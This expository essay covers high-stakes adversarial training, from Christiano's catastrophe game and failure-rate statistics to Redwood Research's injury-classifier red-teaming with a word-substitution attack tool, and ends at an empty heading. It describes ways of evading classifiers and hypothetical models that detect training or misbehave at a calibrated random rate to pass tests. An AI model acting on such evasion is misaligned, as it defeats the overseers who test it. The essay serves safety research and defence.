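# How strong an adversary high-stakes adversarial training requires

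## What does high-stakes adversarial training ask of its adversary?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model more reliable. An adversary, either a person or a program, looks for inputs on which the model fails. Developers add those inputs to the training data with the correct responses, retrain the model, and have the adversary attack the new version. Much of the early research dealt with image classifiers, models that sort pictures into categories, because researchers had found in 2013 that very small changes to a picture's pixels could make a classifier mislabel it. An adversary made up of people whom a developer asks to attack its own system is usually called a red team.

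AI safety researchers want to use adversarial training in high-stakes settings, where a single failure of an AI system could be catastrophic. Ordinary training is poorly suited to these settings because it improves a model's average performance on the training examples, and it has nothing to correct if a failure never appears among them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, give two reasons a failure might not appear. It may depend on circumstances that the training data do not contain, or it may be so rare that nobody has seen it yet.

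### The training loop

In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the loop in very general terms. An agent acts in a series of episodes, each of which leaves a transcript of what the agent observed and did. A judge can rule on whether any transcript, including an invented one, is catastrophic. The agent's developers can consult the judge only during training, because in real use there is no time to wait for a ruling. A single catastrophic transcript in real use means the whole effort has failed.

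With unlimited access to the judge the problem would be easy. Before each real episode the developers would run the agent in every possible environment, add any catastrophic transcript to its training data with a reward of −1, and start over. Christiano observes that this process must come to an end if the agent is a competent learner, because the number of corrections cannot much exceed what it takes to learn the best catastrophe-free behaviour. The trouble lies in "every possible environment". A message of a hundred words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take 10⁴⁰⁰ different forms, and no computer will ever get through them. So Christiano replaces the exhaustive search with an adversary and turns the search into a game:

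1. The agent and the adversary take turns, with the adversary playing the part of the outside world, until they have produced a transcript.
2. If the judge rules the transcript catastrophic, the agent trains on it with a reward of −1, the adversary trains on it with a reward of +1, and the count of games goes back to zero.
3. If the transcript is harmless, the adversary gets −1 and another game begins.
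4. Once the adversary has gone a set number of games without a win, the agent may act for real.

A long run of lost games shows that this adversary could not find a catastrophe. The approach depends on the last step, where the developers want to conclude that the world will not produce one either. This follows only if the adversary is at least as effective at causing a catastrophe as real-world conditions are. Christiano called this a hope, and wrote in the same post that he did not think the approach could work on its own.

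### The formal setting

Ziegler and his co-authors, most of them at Redwood Research, adapted this picture to language models. A system π takes an input x and returns an output y. A catastrophe predicate c(x, y) returns yes if the output must never occur and no otherwise. An overseer can work out c for any example during training, but doing so is expensive. Ziegler and colleagues imagine paying people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs closely, which nobody could afford to do for the hundreds of millions that a deployed system produces. A separate measure records how well the system does its ordinary job on average.

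The second measure is needed because a system that refuses every request never causes a catastrophe. Combining the two measures into one score would not help much, since with any finite penalty for a disaster, enough good service would outweigh it. Christiano also separates the probability of catastrophe from the reward the agent earns if none occurs.

In the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, a "catastrophe" was a sentence in which a story character was injured. A classifier scored each sentence that a text generator proposed, and the system discarded every sentence that scored above a threshold the researchers chose. A lower threshold lets fewer injuries through but discards more harmless sentences, and both effects can be counted.

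In his interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler divides the alignment problem into two parts, the difficulty of judging what a capable system has done and the danger of rare, irreversible failures. High-stakes adversarial training addresses the second and assumes the overseer can already handle the first. A human judge may be good enough for weak systems. But a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person, so Christiano wants the judge to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training.

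Christiano also assumes that some way of behaving is never catastrophic in any environment. A reader pointed out in a comment on his post that this cannot be true if the judge looks only at outcomes, because in some environment the bad outcome will happen regardless of what the agent does. The judge therefore has to evaluate the agent's decision. Christiano's definition is close to this. It counts a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in a plausible situation that people had a right to expect it to handle.

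### Two failure rates

"How often does the system fail?" can mean two things. Suppose that the system samples its answers, so that the same input can lead to different outputs, and let p(x) be the probability of a catastrophe on input x. The deployment failure rate is the average of p(x) over the inputs that actual use supplies. The Alignment Research Center, in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, writes nearly the same quantity as

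$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim D}\,[\,C(M(x))\,]$$

where M is the model, C is a detector of catastrophes and D is a distribution of inputs. The worst-case failure rate is the largest value of p(x) for any single input that the system could meet.

Two hypothetical assistants each answer 100 million requests a year. The first fails only on one odd type of request, which makes up one request in ten million, and it fails on half of those. Its deployment failure rate is 1/10,000,000 × 1/2, or one in 20 million, and its worst-case failure rate is one half. The second has a one in 20 million chance of failing on any given request, so that is both its deployment failure rate and its worst-case failure rate. Each assistant causes five catastrophes a year on average and has less than a one per cent chance of getting through the year without any.

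The two assistants nevertheless differ greatly in how easily an attacker can make them fail. Someone who discovers the odd type of request needs about two attempts to make the first assistant fail. Choosing inputs cleverly doesn't help against the second, so an attacker needs some 20 million attempts on average. If malicious users learn of the weakness and the odd type becomes a hundred times more common, the first assistant's failures rise from five a year to 500, while the second's don't change.

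In his conversation with Filan, Ziegler drew a similar contrast between two kinds of model that behave well in training while pursuing some other aim. One might wait for a striking change in its inputs that shows training is over. The other might misbehave at random, so rarely that it would probably never do so in training but probably would at least once in deployment. Attacks with unusual inputs test for the first kind, and measurements on ordinary inputs test for the second.

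A low worst-case failure rate is an attractive target because the average can't exceed it, so it would guarantee a low failure rate in deployment whoever the users were. It is also much harder to establish, because a single overlooked input can disprove it. Ziegler and colleagues settled for two proxies: how often the system fails on inputs that people have designed to break it, and how hard it is to find a new input that makes it fail.

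### Unrestricted attacks

It matters a great deal which inputs count as ones that the system "could meet". In most research, an "adversarial example" is an image that an attacker has altered only slightly, for instance by shifting each pixel by no more than 8/255 of its range. With this limit, a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat after the change, so a program can tell that the classifier has made a mistake without asking anyone. If the attacker swapped the cat for a dog, the correct answer would change too, and a different output from the classifier would not show a mistake.

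Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why no such limit makes sense when a language model must never produce certain outputs. Whether the model's instructions are harmful does not depend on how close the request was to an earlier, innocent one. Attackers have succeeded with role-play, strings of gibberish and very long prompts, and a user may type any of these. Attacks in the high-stakes setting are therefore unrestricted, meaning the adversary may choose any input.

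Image researchers had already posed a version of this problem. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which a model had to label a picture as a bird or a bicycle, or abstain. Attackers could submit any image. An attack succeeded if the model confidently gave one label to an image that every human judge agreed clearly showed the other, and one success was enough to break a defence. To stop a model from winning by abstaining, the organisers required it to label 80 per cent of a set of ordinary images correctly.

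One reason to let the attacker submit anything is that a defence against one family of attacks may not protect against another. Brown and colleagues mention that a classifier defended against small pixel changes can still misclassify a picture that has been rotated slightly. The drawback of allowing any input is that attacks can no longer be marked automatically, so people have to look at each one and decide what the right answer was.

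Even an "unrestricted" adversary has some limits. Brown and colleagues exclude ambiguous pictures, Christiano excludes implausible situations, and Rando and colleagues remark that asking a model to repeat a harmful text exposes no new weakness. A judge has to apply these limits case by case, and no program can measure them the way it measures a change in pixels.

High-stakes adversarial training is much harder than defending against pixel-limited attacks, because it requires far fewer failures against an adversary with far more freedom. Rando and colleagues regard even the pixel-limited problem as mostly unsolved after a decade of work. In 2022, Ziegler put typical success against such attacks on a standard image benchmark at around 50 per cent, and said his own team wanted as many nines of reliability as it could get.

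### What the adversary has to deliver

The adversary must at least find an input that makes the system fail, and even this may be too hard when the system is good. The Alignment Research Center warns that as catastrophes become extremely rare, a red team may be unable to search long enough to find even one.

An input that makes the system fail is useful only if the overseer recognizes the failure. In the bird-or-bicycle contest, people decide this by looking at the picture and voting. Failures are much harder to judge in language models. Rando and colleagues report that many automatic judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when the answer is harmless, and that people without expertise struggle to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. If the judge misses real catastrophes, the adversary gets no credit for finding them and the model never trains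 on them, while false alarms teach the adversary to produce inputs that trigger more of them.

Training also needs more than one bad input, because a model trained on a single one may learn to avoid only that input. Ziegler and colleagues' hopes for the method depend on attacks that "sufficiently cover the space of catastrophic inputs". They used a second language model to paraphrase the failures that people had found, partly because people can check an example much faster than they can write one. But paraphrases of one trick do little to fix an unrelated weakness.

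All this has to happen before deployment. In Christiano's formulation, discovering a catastrophe after it has occurred doesn't count. The adversary therefore has to find catastrophic inputs before any user does. The Alignment Research Center notes that some users may search for such inputs on purpose, with more resources than the developers had.

Whether an adversary can do this work depends on its access to the model, its budget and the form of what it may submit. With the least access, it sees only the model's answers. The people who attacked the injury classifier also saw its score, and could tell from small changes in it whether an edit was bringing them closer to a failure. Full access includes the activations, which are the numbers the network computes between its input and its output, and the gradients, which show how a slight change in each of the network's numbers would change the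 result. An adversary can follow the gradients towards a failure instead of having to find one by chance. Developers have full access to their own models, but outsiders who use a commercial model over the internet usually do not, and the model may change without notice.

The adversary's budget is its hours of skilled work, queries to the model, computing time or rulings from the overseer, whichever runs out first. In Brown and colleagues' contest, the limit was rulings. Attackers had the complete code and the trained model, but each team could submit only ten images a day because people had to judge them.

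Under the strictest rule, the adversary must produce an actual input that anyone can run to make the system fail. Looser rules let it alter activations directly or submit a pseudo-input, which describes a situation the adversary cannot construct. Developers can therefore give their adversary better access than any outsider has and accept evidence that no outsider could use, but they cannot easily match the outsiders' combined budget.

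### Malign and benign failures

Christiano asks for protection only against failures he calls malign, in which the system keeps acting competently but toward a goal that nobody intended. He calls a failure benign when the system meets something new, does not know how to handle it and performs badly. The resulting behavior may be erratic, or it may serve an outside attacker, as a computer security hole does.

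He demands a guarantee only against malign failures. He thinks ruling out benign failures in the worst case is neither necessary nor possible. Benign failures can do great damage when the stakes are high, as human incompetence can, but unlike malign failures they don't systematically push events against human interests. Malign failures would threaten humanity even if there were no other dangerous technology. He also thinks they are less likely than benign failures and easier to prevent.

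Christiano's argument for that last point is that training shapes only the parts of a network that do something on the training data, so a part that stays idle throughout training cannot become intelligent. Competent misbehaviour must therefore rely on parts that were already active in training, under conditions that did not trigger the harm. If so, there is something for an inspector to find before the first failure. Christiano calls the reasoning extremely subtle. He also concedes that the line between the two categories can blur, as when a system guesses people's preferences slightly wrongly and then pursues the wrong guess with all its ability.

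Jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model past its safeguards, are a borderline case. Christiano's wording counts behaviour that serves an outside attacker as benign, yet a jailbroken model may apply its full competence to the harmful task. The injury classifier's misses are easier to categorise. Ziegler and colleagues attribute many of them to a small model that did not understand what it was reading, which makes those misses benign.

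The narrower demand lets the adversary ignore inputs that merely confuse the model, but it makes another part of the task harder. A system capable of malign failure may also be able to notice when it is being tested. The Alignment Research Center lists this as one way catastrophic behaviour could survive adversarial training, since the system would behave well whenever it suspected that it was in training. Against such a system, the adversary needs inputs that the system cannot distinguish from real use.

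## How much faster than random testing must the search be?

Developers can test a system without an adversary by drawing inputs at random from the kind of use they expect, running the system on them, and having the overseer check the outputs. An adversary is worth having only if it does better than random testing, so this section starts with what random tests can prove about rare failures.

### What a clean run of random tests proves

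Let p be the deployment failure rate, and suppose that every use is an independent draw with the same p. One use passes without a catastrophe with probability 1 − p, and n uses all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np},$$

which is close to np when np is small. If the developers expect a billion uses and will accept a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe over all of them, np must be about 0.01. That puts p at about 10⁻¹¹, or one failure in a hundred billion uses.

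Now suppose that the developers run m random tests and see no failure. This doesn't prove that p is zero, because a system with a small p will often pass m tests by luck. But the larger p is, the less likely such luck becomes. Setting the probability of a clean run to 5 per cent gives the largest p that the developers cannot rule out at 95 per cent confidence:

$$(1-p)^m = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{m} \approx \frac{3}{m}.$$

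Statisticians call this the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, credit it to papers from the early 1980s and call it very accurate when the number of trials is large. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who claimed their operations had no mortality. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients can rule out a death rate above about 3 per cent, but not a rate of 2 per cent.

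By the same rule, the developers need about 3 × 10¹¹ clean tests to show that p is below 10⁻¹¹, or 300 tests for every use they expect. This ratio doesn't depend on the size of the deployment, because a factor of 100 comes from the 1 per cent risk and a factor of three from the 95 per cent confidence. At one test a second, the tests would take about 9,500 years. Many copies of a model can run at once, but the overseer also has to judge every output.

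### The speed-up an adversary needs

If a million random tests produce no failures, they show only that p is below 3 × 10⁻⁶. A system at that limit would cause about 3,000 catastrophes in a billion uses.

An adversary helps by choosing tests that are more likely to fail. Its speed-up, s, is the number of failures it finds per test divided by the number that random sampling finds per test. Each of its tests fails with probability sp, so a million tests without a failure show that sp is below 3 × 10⁻⁶. To lower the limit on p to 10⁻¹¹, the adversary needs a speed-up of 300,000. The table gives the required speed-up for other test budgets and deployments, always for a 1 per cent risk and 95 per cent confidence.

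| Expected uses | 10,000 tests | 1 million tests | 100 million tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30,000 | 300 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 30 million | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 trillion | 30 billion | 300 million | 3 million |

The first column is the realistic one if people must examine each output closely, since Ziegler and colleagues expected to pay for a few tens of thousands of such checks.

Against a system with p at exactly 10⁻¹¹, an adversary with a speed-up of 300,000 would still find a failure in only about three tests out of a million. The speed-up also depends on the system. An adversary can do no better than to repeat the input most likely to cause a failure, so its speed-up can't exceed the worst-case failure rate divided by the deployment failure rate. That limit is ten million for the assistant that fails on half of one odd type of request, but only one for the assistant with the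 same tiny chance of failing on every request.

The guarantee depends on the adversary's smallest speed-up on any kind of failure, so an average speed-up of 300,000 is not enough either. A kind is a group of failing inputs with a shared cause. Suppose a system has two kinds, equally common in use, and the adversary has a speed-up of 600,000 on one and 1 on the other. Its average is slightly above the requirement, but after a million tests without a failure, the second kind could still have a rate as high as 3 × 10⁻⁶, the same limit that random testing would give.

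Random testing has the advantage of sampling every kind of failure as often as it will occur in use, including kinds nobody has thought of, so one run without failures limits their combined rate. Developers who search for each kind separately must add up the separate limits. Ten limits of 10⁻¹¹, for example, add up to 10⁻¹⁰, which is ten times the target. The sum may also overstate the real risk, because combining several rule-of-three limits compounds their conservatism, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*.

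### Hubinger's formula

The rule of three puts a limit on p but does not give the probability that the system will fail in deployment, which also depends on what the developers believed about p before testing. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger calculated this probability in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post about adversarial training for models that might hide their aims. He assumed a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start.

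Under this prior, the probability of m clean training steps is the average of (1 − p)ᵐ over all values of p:

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^m\,dp = \frac{1}{m+1}.$$

Likewise, the probability that m training steps and n deployment steps are all clean is 1/(m + n + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability of a clean deployment after clean training, (m + 1)/(m + n + 1). The probability of at least one failure in deployment is what remains:

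$$P(\text{failure in deployment}) = \frac{n}{m+n+1}.$$

If deployment is as long as training, the risk is about one half. To reduce it to 1 per cent, m must be about 99 times n, or roughly 10¹¹ clean steps for a billion uses. The rule of three gives a figure three times as large, which is a small difference on this scale. Hubinger concludes that developers are fairly safe if training is much longer than deployment, but that this condition is hard to meet.

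He also considers disasters that require d separate failures, where the probability of disaster is roughly the single-failure probability raised to the power d. For two failures, a 1 per cent risk of disaster corresponds to a 10 per cent risk of one failure, so m need only be nine times n. This greatly reduces the requirement, but it doesn't help when a single failure is catastrophic.

These calculations all assume that tests and uses are independent draws from the same distribution. Retraining breaks this assumption because each round produces a different model, so clean tests of an earlier version do not count for the new one. Christiano's game allows for this by resetting the count of games to zero whenever the adversary wins. Users also break the assumption when they learn of a weakness and exploit it.

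The model itself may be the most serious problem. Hubinger argues that identical draws seem to require that nothing detectable distinguishes training from deployment, which is especially hard to arrange if the model is looking for a difference. And even with identical draws, a model could misbehave at random, at a rate suited to the length of the test. Suppose that it wants to get through m training steps without misbehaving and then misbehave at least once in n deployment steps. If y is its chance of behaving well at each step, it does best to maximise

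$$y^m(1-y^n),$$

and the maximum is at yⁿ = m/(m + n). Once such a model has passed training, its chance of misbehaving in deployment is n/(m + n), almost exactly the figure from the uniform prior. The uniform prior can look too gloomy for a system that its developers built with care. Against this model it is about right.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers used this arithmetic for aircraft software long before anyone applied it to AI. Authorities wanted critical software to fail less than once in a billion hours. In 1993, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, used the same expression, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, to calculate how long it would take to test such a claim. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, a single copy would have to run for over a million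 years on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years.

Butler and Finelli then asked whether finding and fixing bugs could shorten the wait. This process is the closest parallel to adversarial training, except that the tests were random. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate had fallen from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. They extended the trend and found that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required reliability, and that finding the twenty-third bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

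*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Programmers tend to find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so each takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability less. In one military command system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time between failures grew less than fourfold. Fixes can also introduce new faults, and the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time afterwards.

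Their paper contains a continuous-time version of Hubinger's formula. After t₀ hours without a failure, an observer with no useful prior knowledge should put the chance of surviving another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand hours without a failure therefore give only an even chance of surviving the next thousand. An observer can be more confident than this only if they had stronger beliefs about the program before the test. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone sees 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that the program has an even chance of surviving a million. That person must have put the chance at about 46 per cent before the test began, so almost all their confidence comes from whatever justified the prior, and very little from the test.

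Redundant software still needs extensive testing, because its versions may not fail independently. If three teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote, it fails only when at least two versions are wrong at once. If each version fails independently at a rate of one in a million, that happens about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others for every team. Butler and Finelli point out that proving the versions independent at very low failure rates would take as much testing as proving the whole system reliable. Multiplying together the failure rates of several AI safeguards also assumes, without proof, that they fail independently.

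Testing has become much easier since 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that fast computers can now simulate very long tests, but they think the basic message of their 1993 paper still holds. As the number of tests grows, they say, the main doubt shifts to whether the test set-up is realistic and whether the judge of correctness can be trusted. They add that the limit on what tests can prove depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can practically collect, and that their earlier paper did not set a fixed number, though it is commonly read that way.

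### A measured speed-up

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind built an adversary and measured how much faster it found failures than random testing did (*Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, 2018). They used two simulated tasks. In one, a trained agent drives a car around a track and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, it controls a humanoid body and fails if the body falls. Each test is an episode that starts from a particular track shape or standing pose. The simulator judges the outcome, so the tests need no human overseer.

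The adversary had to learn which starting conditions were dangerous, but a good agent provides few failures to learn from. The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Earlier versions of the same agent had fallen much more often, and the team already had those records from training. The team used the records to train a neural network that predicts the probability of failure from a given starting condition. The search then drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

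| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find one failure, learned search | 5 | 33 |
| Speed-up | 198 | 3,100 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, learned search | 750 | 15,000 |
| Saving | 14-fold | 34-fold |

The search figures are medians over five agents. For the humanoid, random testing would need over 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's entire training, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one fall. The learned search's speedup was smaller in hours than in episodes because its predictor took time to train. Random testing took 77 hours to find a humanoid failure, and the learned search was 61 times faster, including the 70 minutes of training.

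The lower half of the table covers a harder task, estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three. The adversary deliberately oversamples dangerous starts, so each failure it finds must be weighted down in proportion. For example, a start picked 1,000 times as often as in ordinary use gets a weight of one thousandth. Uesato and colleagues note that a search for one failure can succeed by exploiting a single weakness, while an efficient estimate has to sample all of them. This is probably part of why the saving is so much smaller than the speed-up. The smaller figures may be the better guide for a developer who needs a guarantee about every kind of failure.

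The team also tried a simpler adversary that re-ran the starts from which the agent had failed during training. It usually beat random testing. But it found no failures in one of the five humanoid agents, which had learned to handle all of those starts but still fell when started from others.

Even the best of these speed-ups is about a hundredth of the 300,000-fold gain that a billion uses would require. But the agents tested were fairly unreliable, which limited the possible speed-up. An agent that crashes once in 1,000 episodes allows a speed-up of at most 1,000, so the driving adversary reached a fifth of the maximum. Rarer failures allow larger speed-ups but give the predictor less to learn from. The method also assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail in ways related to the final agent's failures, and Uesato and colleagues say it is insufficient when this assumption does not hold.

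A speed-up is also hard to verify on the systems where it is most needed. The team ran five million episodes per agent to find out how often each one failed under random testing. Nobody could do the same for a system that fails once in a hundred billion uses. Its developers would have to measure the speed-up on a weaker system and assume it carries over, or find a way to extrapolate from near-failures.

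## How far do human attackers with tools get?

Uesato and colleagues could automate the whole search for failures because a simulator judged the results. When only a person can recognise a failure, people have to take part in the search. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, paid contractors to attack its injury classifier and gave them software to help. It then trained the classifier on what they found and timed them as they attacked it again.

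### The task and the models

Ziegler and colleagues gave a language model three sentences from a story and had it write a fourth, which was not allowed to introduce injuries. They chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them and small models can do the task acceptably. A sentence counted as injurious if, on the most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an injury already mentioned was worse than it had seemed. The harm had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted as injuries.

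The stories came from an archive of about 300 gigabytes of fan fiction. The team further trained the generator, a language model called GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters, on the same archive. They accidentally used only the first part of the archive in alphabetical order for this training, so the generator produced far too much text about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. Ziegler conceded to Filan that this may have narrowed the range of injuries in the tests.

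The classifier was a separate, much smaller model with 304 million parameters. It read the three sentences and the proposed fourth, which together make up a "snippet". If it rejected 100 proposals for the same story, the system stopped generating them.

To train the first version of the classifier, the team collected 166,210 snippets and had contractors label them. Injuries are rare in ordinary stories, so the team used rules of thumb to find likely cases. One rule looked for the word "sliced" near a weapon and away from words like "bread". These rules raised the share of injurious snippets to 10 per cent. More than 100 people labelled snippets, but 25 did over 95 per cent of the work. When a labeller was unsure, the team treated the snippet as injurious. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied some of the contractors, described the goal as 99.999 per cent reliability, at a time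 when 95 or 99 per cent was usual.

### Three attacks

In the first attack, contractors wrote snippets by hand on a web page that showed them the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet once its score fell below 5 per cent, if they believed it still described an injury. This produced 1,492 snippets for training.

For the second attack, the team had the language model GPT-3 paraphrase the handwritten snippets. They threw away every paraphrase the classifier flagged and kept going until they had five to ten that it accepted for each original. This was cheap and added 12,514 snippets.

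The third attack gave contractors a software tool and added 4,904 snippets. Contractors started from a snippet that was already injurious, instead of inventing a scene, and edited it until the classifier missed the injury. Clicking on a word opened a menu of replacements. A second language model proposed words that plausibly fit the gap, and the tool sorted them by how far each would lower the classifier's score. Contractors could also click between two words to insert a new one. In a screenshot of the tool, the starting snippet scores 68 per cent, and the menu offers "blade", "scythe" and "hammer", among others.

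The tool also highlighted in yellow the words that mattered most to the score, a technique called a saliency map. It chose them by computing how much the score would change if the numbers representing each word changed slightly. The contractors used the highlighting as a rough guide to which words were worth replacing.

The software could find edits that lowered the score, but it could not detect whether the edited sentence still described an injury, so the contractor had to choose edits that preserved the injury. Ziegler told Filan that fully automatic attacks from the research literature had the same problem. He said that if the team had been able to build a model that reliably detected whether an injury remained, they should have used that model as the classifier.

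The three totals count all submissions, including many that were not injurious. Labellers judged 46 per cent of the manual snippets, 21 per cent of the paraphrases and 62 per cent of the tool-assisted rewrites to be injurious, which gives roughly 700, 2,600 and 3,000 successful attacks respectively. The paraphrases therefore made up two thirds of the adversarial data but fewer than half of the successful attacks.

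Ziegler and colleagues let contractors write fourth sentences that the generator would almost never produce, partly because a ban would have slowed the contractors down. They also wanted to expose every weakness in the filter, including those their own generator would never exploit, because a powerful system with its own aims might deliberately choose an unusual output to get past its filter.

### The threshold and the random tests

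The team looked for the strictest threshold that would leave the stories about as good as before. Raters compared sentences from the filtered and unfiltered systems, and a 50 per cent preference for the filtered ones would mean no loss of quality. For each version of the classifier, the team chose the lowest threshold at which they could be confident that this preference stayed above 48 per cent.

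At the resulting thresholds, the system discarded any sentence that scored above about 0.2 per cent, which meant more than half of what the generator proposed. The filtered sentences still won between 49.2 and 49.6 per cent of comparisons. Ziegler told Filan that storytelling probably made this easier, because a story can reasonably continue in many ways. In Go, only a few moves may be good, and a filter this strict would probably discard some of them.

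The team then compared four classifiers. They trained the baseline only on ordinary story data, and added the snippets from one more attack for each of the others. Each adversarial snippet replaced an ordinary one, so all four classifiers trained on the same number of snippets.

For the random test, contractors labelled 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The baseline, third and fourth classifiers each missed two of these, and the second missed three. The researchers then estimated how often the whole system would let an injury through. They gave extra weight to story openings that tend to lead to injuries, because the generator needs more tries there and each try gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake.

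Ziegler and colleagues put the failure rate at 0.003 per cent with the baseline classifier (95 per cent interval 0 to 0.007 per cent) and 0.002 per cent with the final one (0 to 0.0056 per cent), so the test does not show a difference. They also suspect that the true uncertainty is larger, because they found so few failures that they could easily have missed a rare kind that counts heavily toward the rate.

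Without any filter, 2.4 per cent of the generator's sentences contained injuries. The baseline classifier, with ordinary training and a strict threshold, had already cut that rate about 800-fold. Adversarial training did not measurably improve on this for ordinary inputs. Even at 0.002 per cent, the system would produce about 20,000 sentences containing injuries in a billion uses.

### The timed attacks

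Adversarial training made more difference when people were trying to break the classifier. In the main test, contractors used the tool to attack all four versions over 14 days. Each contractor attacked one randomly chosen version a day, without knowing which, and clocked in and out. Other contractors then checked whether the submitted snippets were injurious. The average time per success rose with each round of adversarial data. In a smaller experiment, Ziegler and colleagues also had contractors attack the first and last versions without the tool.

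| Minutes per successful attack (95% interval) | Baseline classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| Gain from the tool | about 1.5 times | about 1.7 times |

Adversarial training doubled the work for an attacker with the tool and slightly more than doubled it for an attacker without the tool. The second result has a wide interval, from 1.5 to 3.5 times.

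The team also tried the attacks made against each version on the other three. The final classifier caught most of the snippets that had fooled earlier versions, but snippets that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. This suggests that training had removed some weaknesses without adding many new ones, and that the remaining weaknesses had been there from the beginning. The test was fairly easy, though, because the final classifier had trained on thousands of snippets made with the same tool. Ziegler also told Filan that there were probably other kinds of attack against which the project had made little progress.

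Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, asked in a comment on Redwood's announcement whether the project had worked. He had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough to make finding a failure impossible for a person without tools and very hard for a person with them. He wrote that several successive doublings might eventually amount to a guarantee, but that the first is probably much easier to achieve than those that follow. The time an attacker needs to find a single failure would have to double another 12 times to go from 26 minutes to a working year.

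Ziegler agreed that much work remained, but argued that the classifier was quite robust compared with ordinary machine-learning models, almost all of which are trivial to break. He guessed that a person without tools would need at least several hours to find a clear-cut failure in it. He also thought the project had made more progress on attack than on defence. A few thousand examples are not many for a model of this size, and he expected much larger models to learn more from each one. Larger models also cost more to build, so developers could spend more on adversarial training without raising the total cost much.

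Another critic thought the outcome was predictable, given the long record of failed attempts to defend image classifiers. Others replied that it was fairer to compare Redwood's classifier with text classifiers trained on examples that people had written to fool them. One member of the Redwood project had fooled one such model, a sentiment classifier from Meta, by hand in about ten minutes, but had needed the tool to fool Redwood's.

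### What the tool was worth

The measured gain from the tool is much smaller than the tenfold gain Redwood claimed in an early version of the paper. That figure came from an informal trial with one contractor, who produced a successful attack every 20 minutes with the tool and one in three and a half hours without it.

The slower rate therefore rests on a single success. In the later experiment, contractors without the tool needed 44 minutes on average against a classifier with more adversarial training. At that pace, a contractor would have succeeded nearly five times in three and a half hours. The contractor in the trial may have been unlucky, or unusually dependent on the tool. In the final version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues report only the measured times, and add that contractors found the work significantly more frustrating without the tool.

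Redwood also compared the attacks with random testing. At a failure rate of 0.003 per cent, people would have to label about 30,000 random outputs to find one failure, which would cost around $10,000. A contractor with the tool found one in 13 minutes, for about $8. Redwood concluded that the attack was about 1,000 times cheaper.

A reader objected that this comparison was not like-for-like, because contractors without the tool would also find failures much faster than random sampling does. Ziegler's team agreed, and the timed experiment supports the objection. At the same hourly rate, 20 minutes of work costs about $12, so finding a failure without the tool was already about 800 times cheaper than finding one by random testing. Nearly all of the advantage came from having a person look for failures on purpose, and the tool multiplied that advantage by about one and a half.

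The advantage is even larger if the overseer's judgement is the scarce resource. Labellers confirmed an injury in 84 per cent of the tool-assisted rewrites from the final test, while only about 0.003 per cent of the baseline system's ordinary outputs contained one. Judging a rewrite was therefore nearly 30,000 times more likely to reveal a failure than judging an ordinary output. That is about a tenth of the speed-up needed to cover a billion uses with a million tests. But a million attacks at 13 minutes each would take more than 100 working years.

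There is also a reason not to use this figure as a speed-up for bounding the deployment failure rate. The generator would hardly ever have written many of the contractors' sentences, so the ease of finding them is weak evidence of how often the system fails in normal use. In the experiment, adversarial training doubled the attackers' work but did not change the failure rate on ordinary outputs. The contractors also concentrated on a narrow range of failures. Ziegler told Filan that they had relied on a handful of strategies and that there were almost certainly others.

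### Borderline injuries

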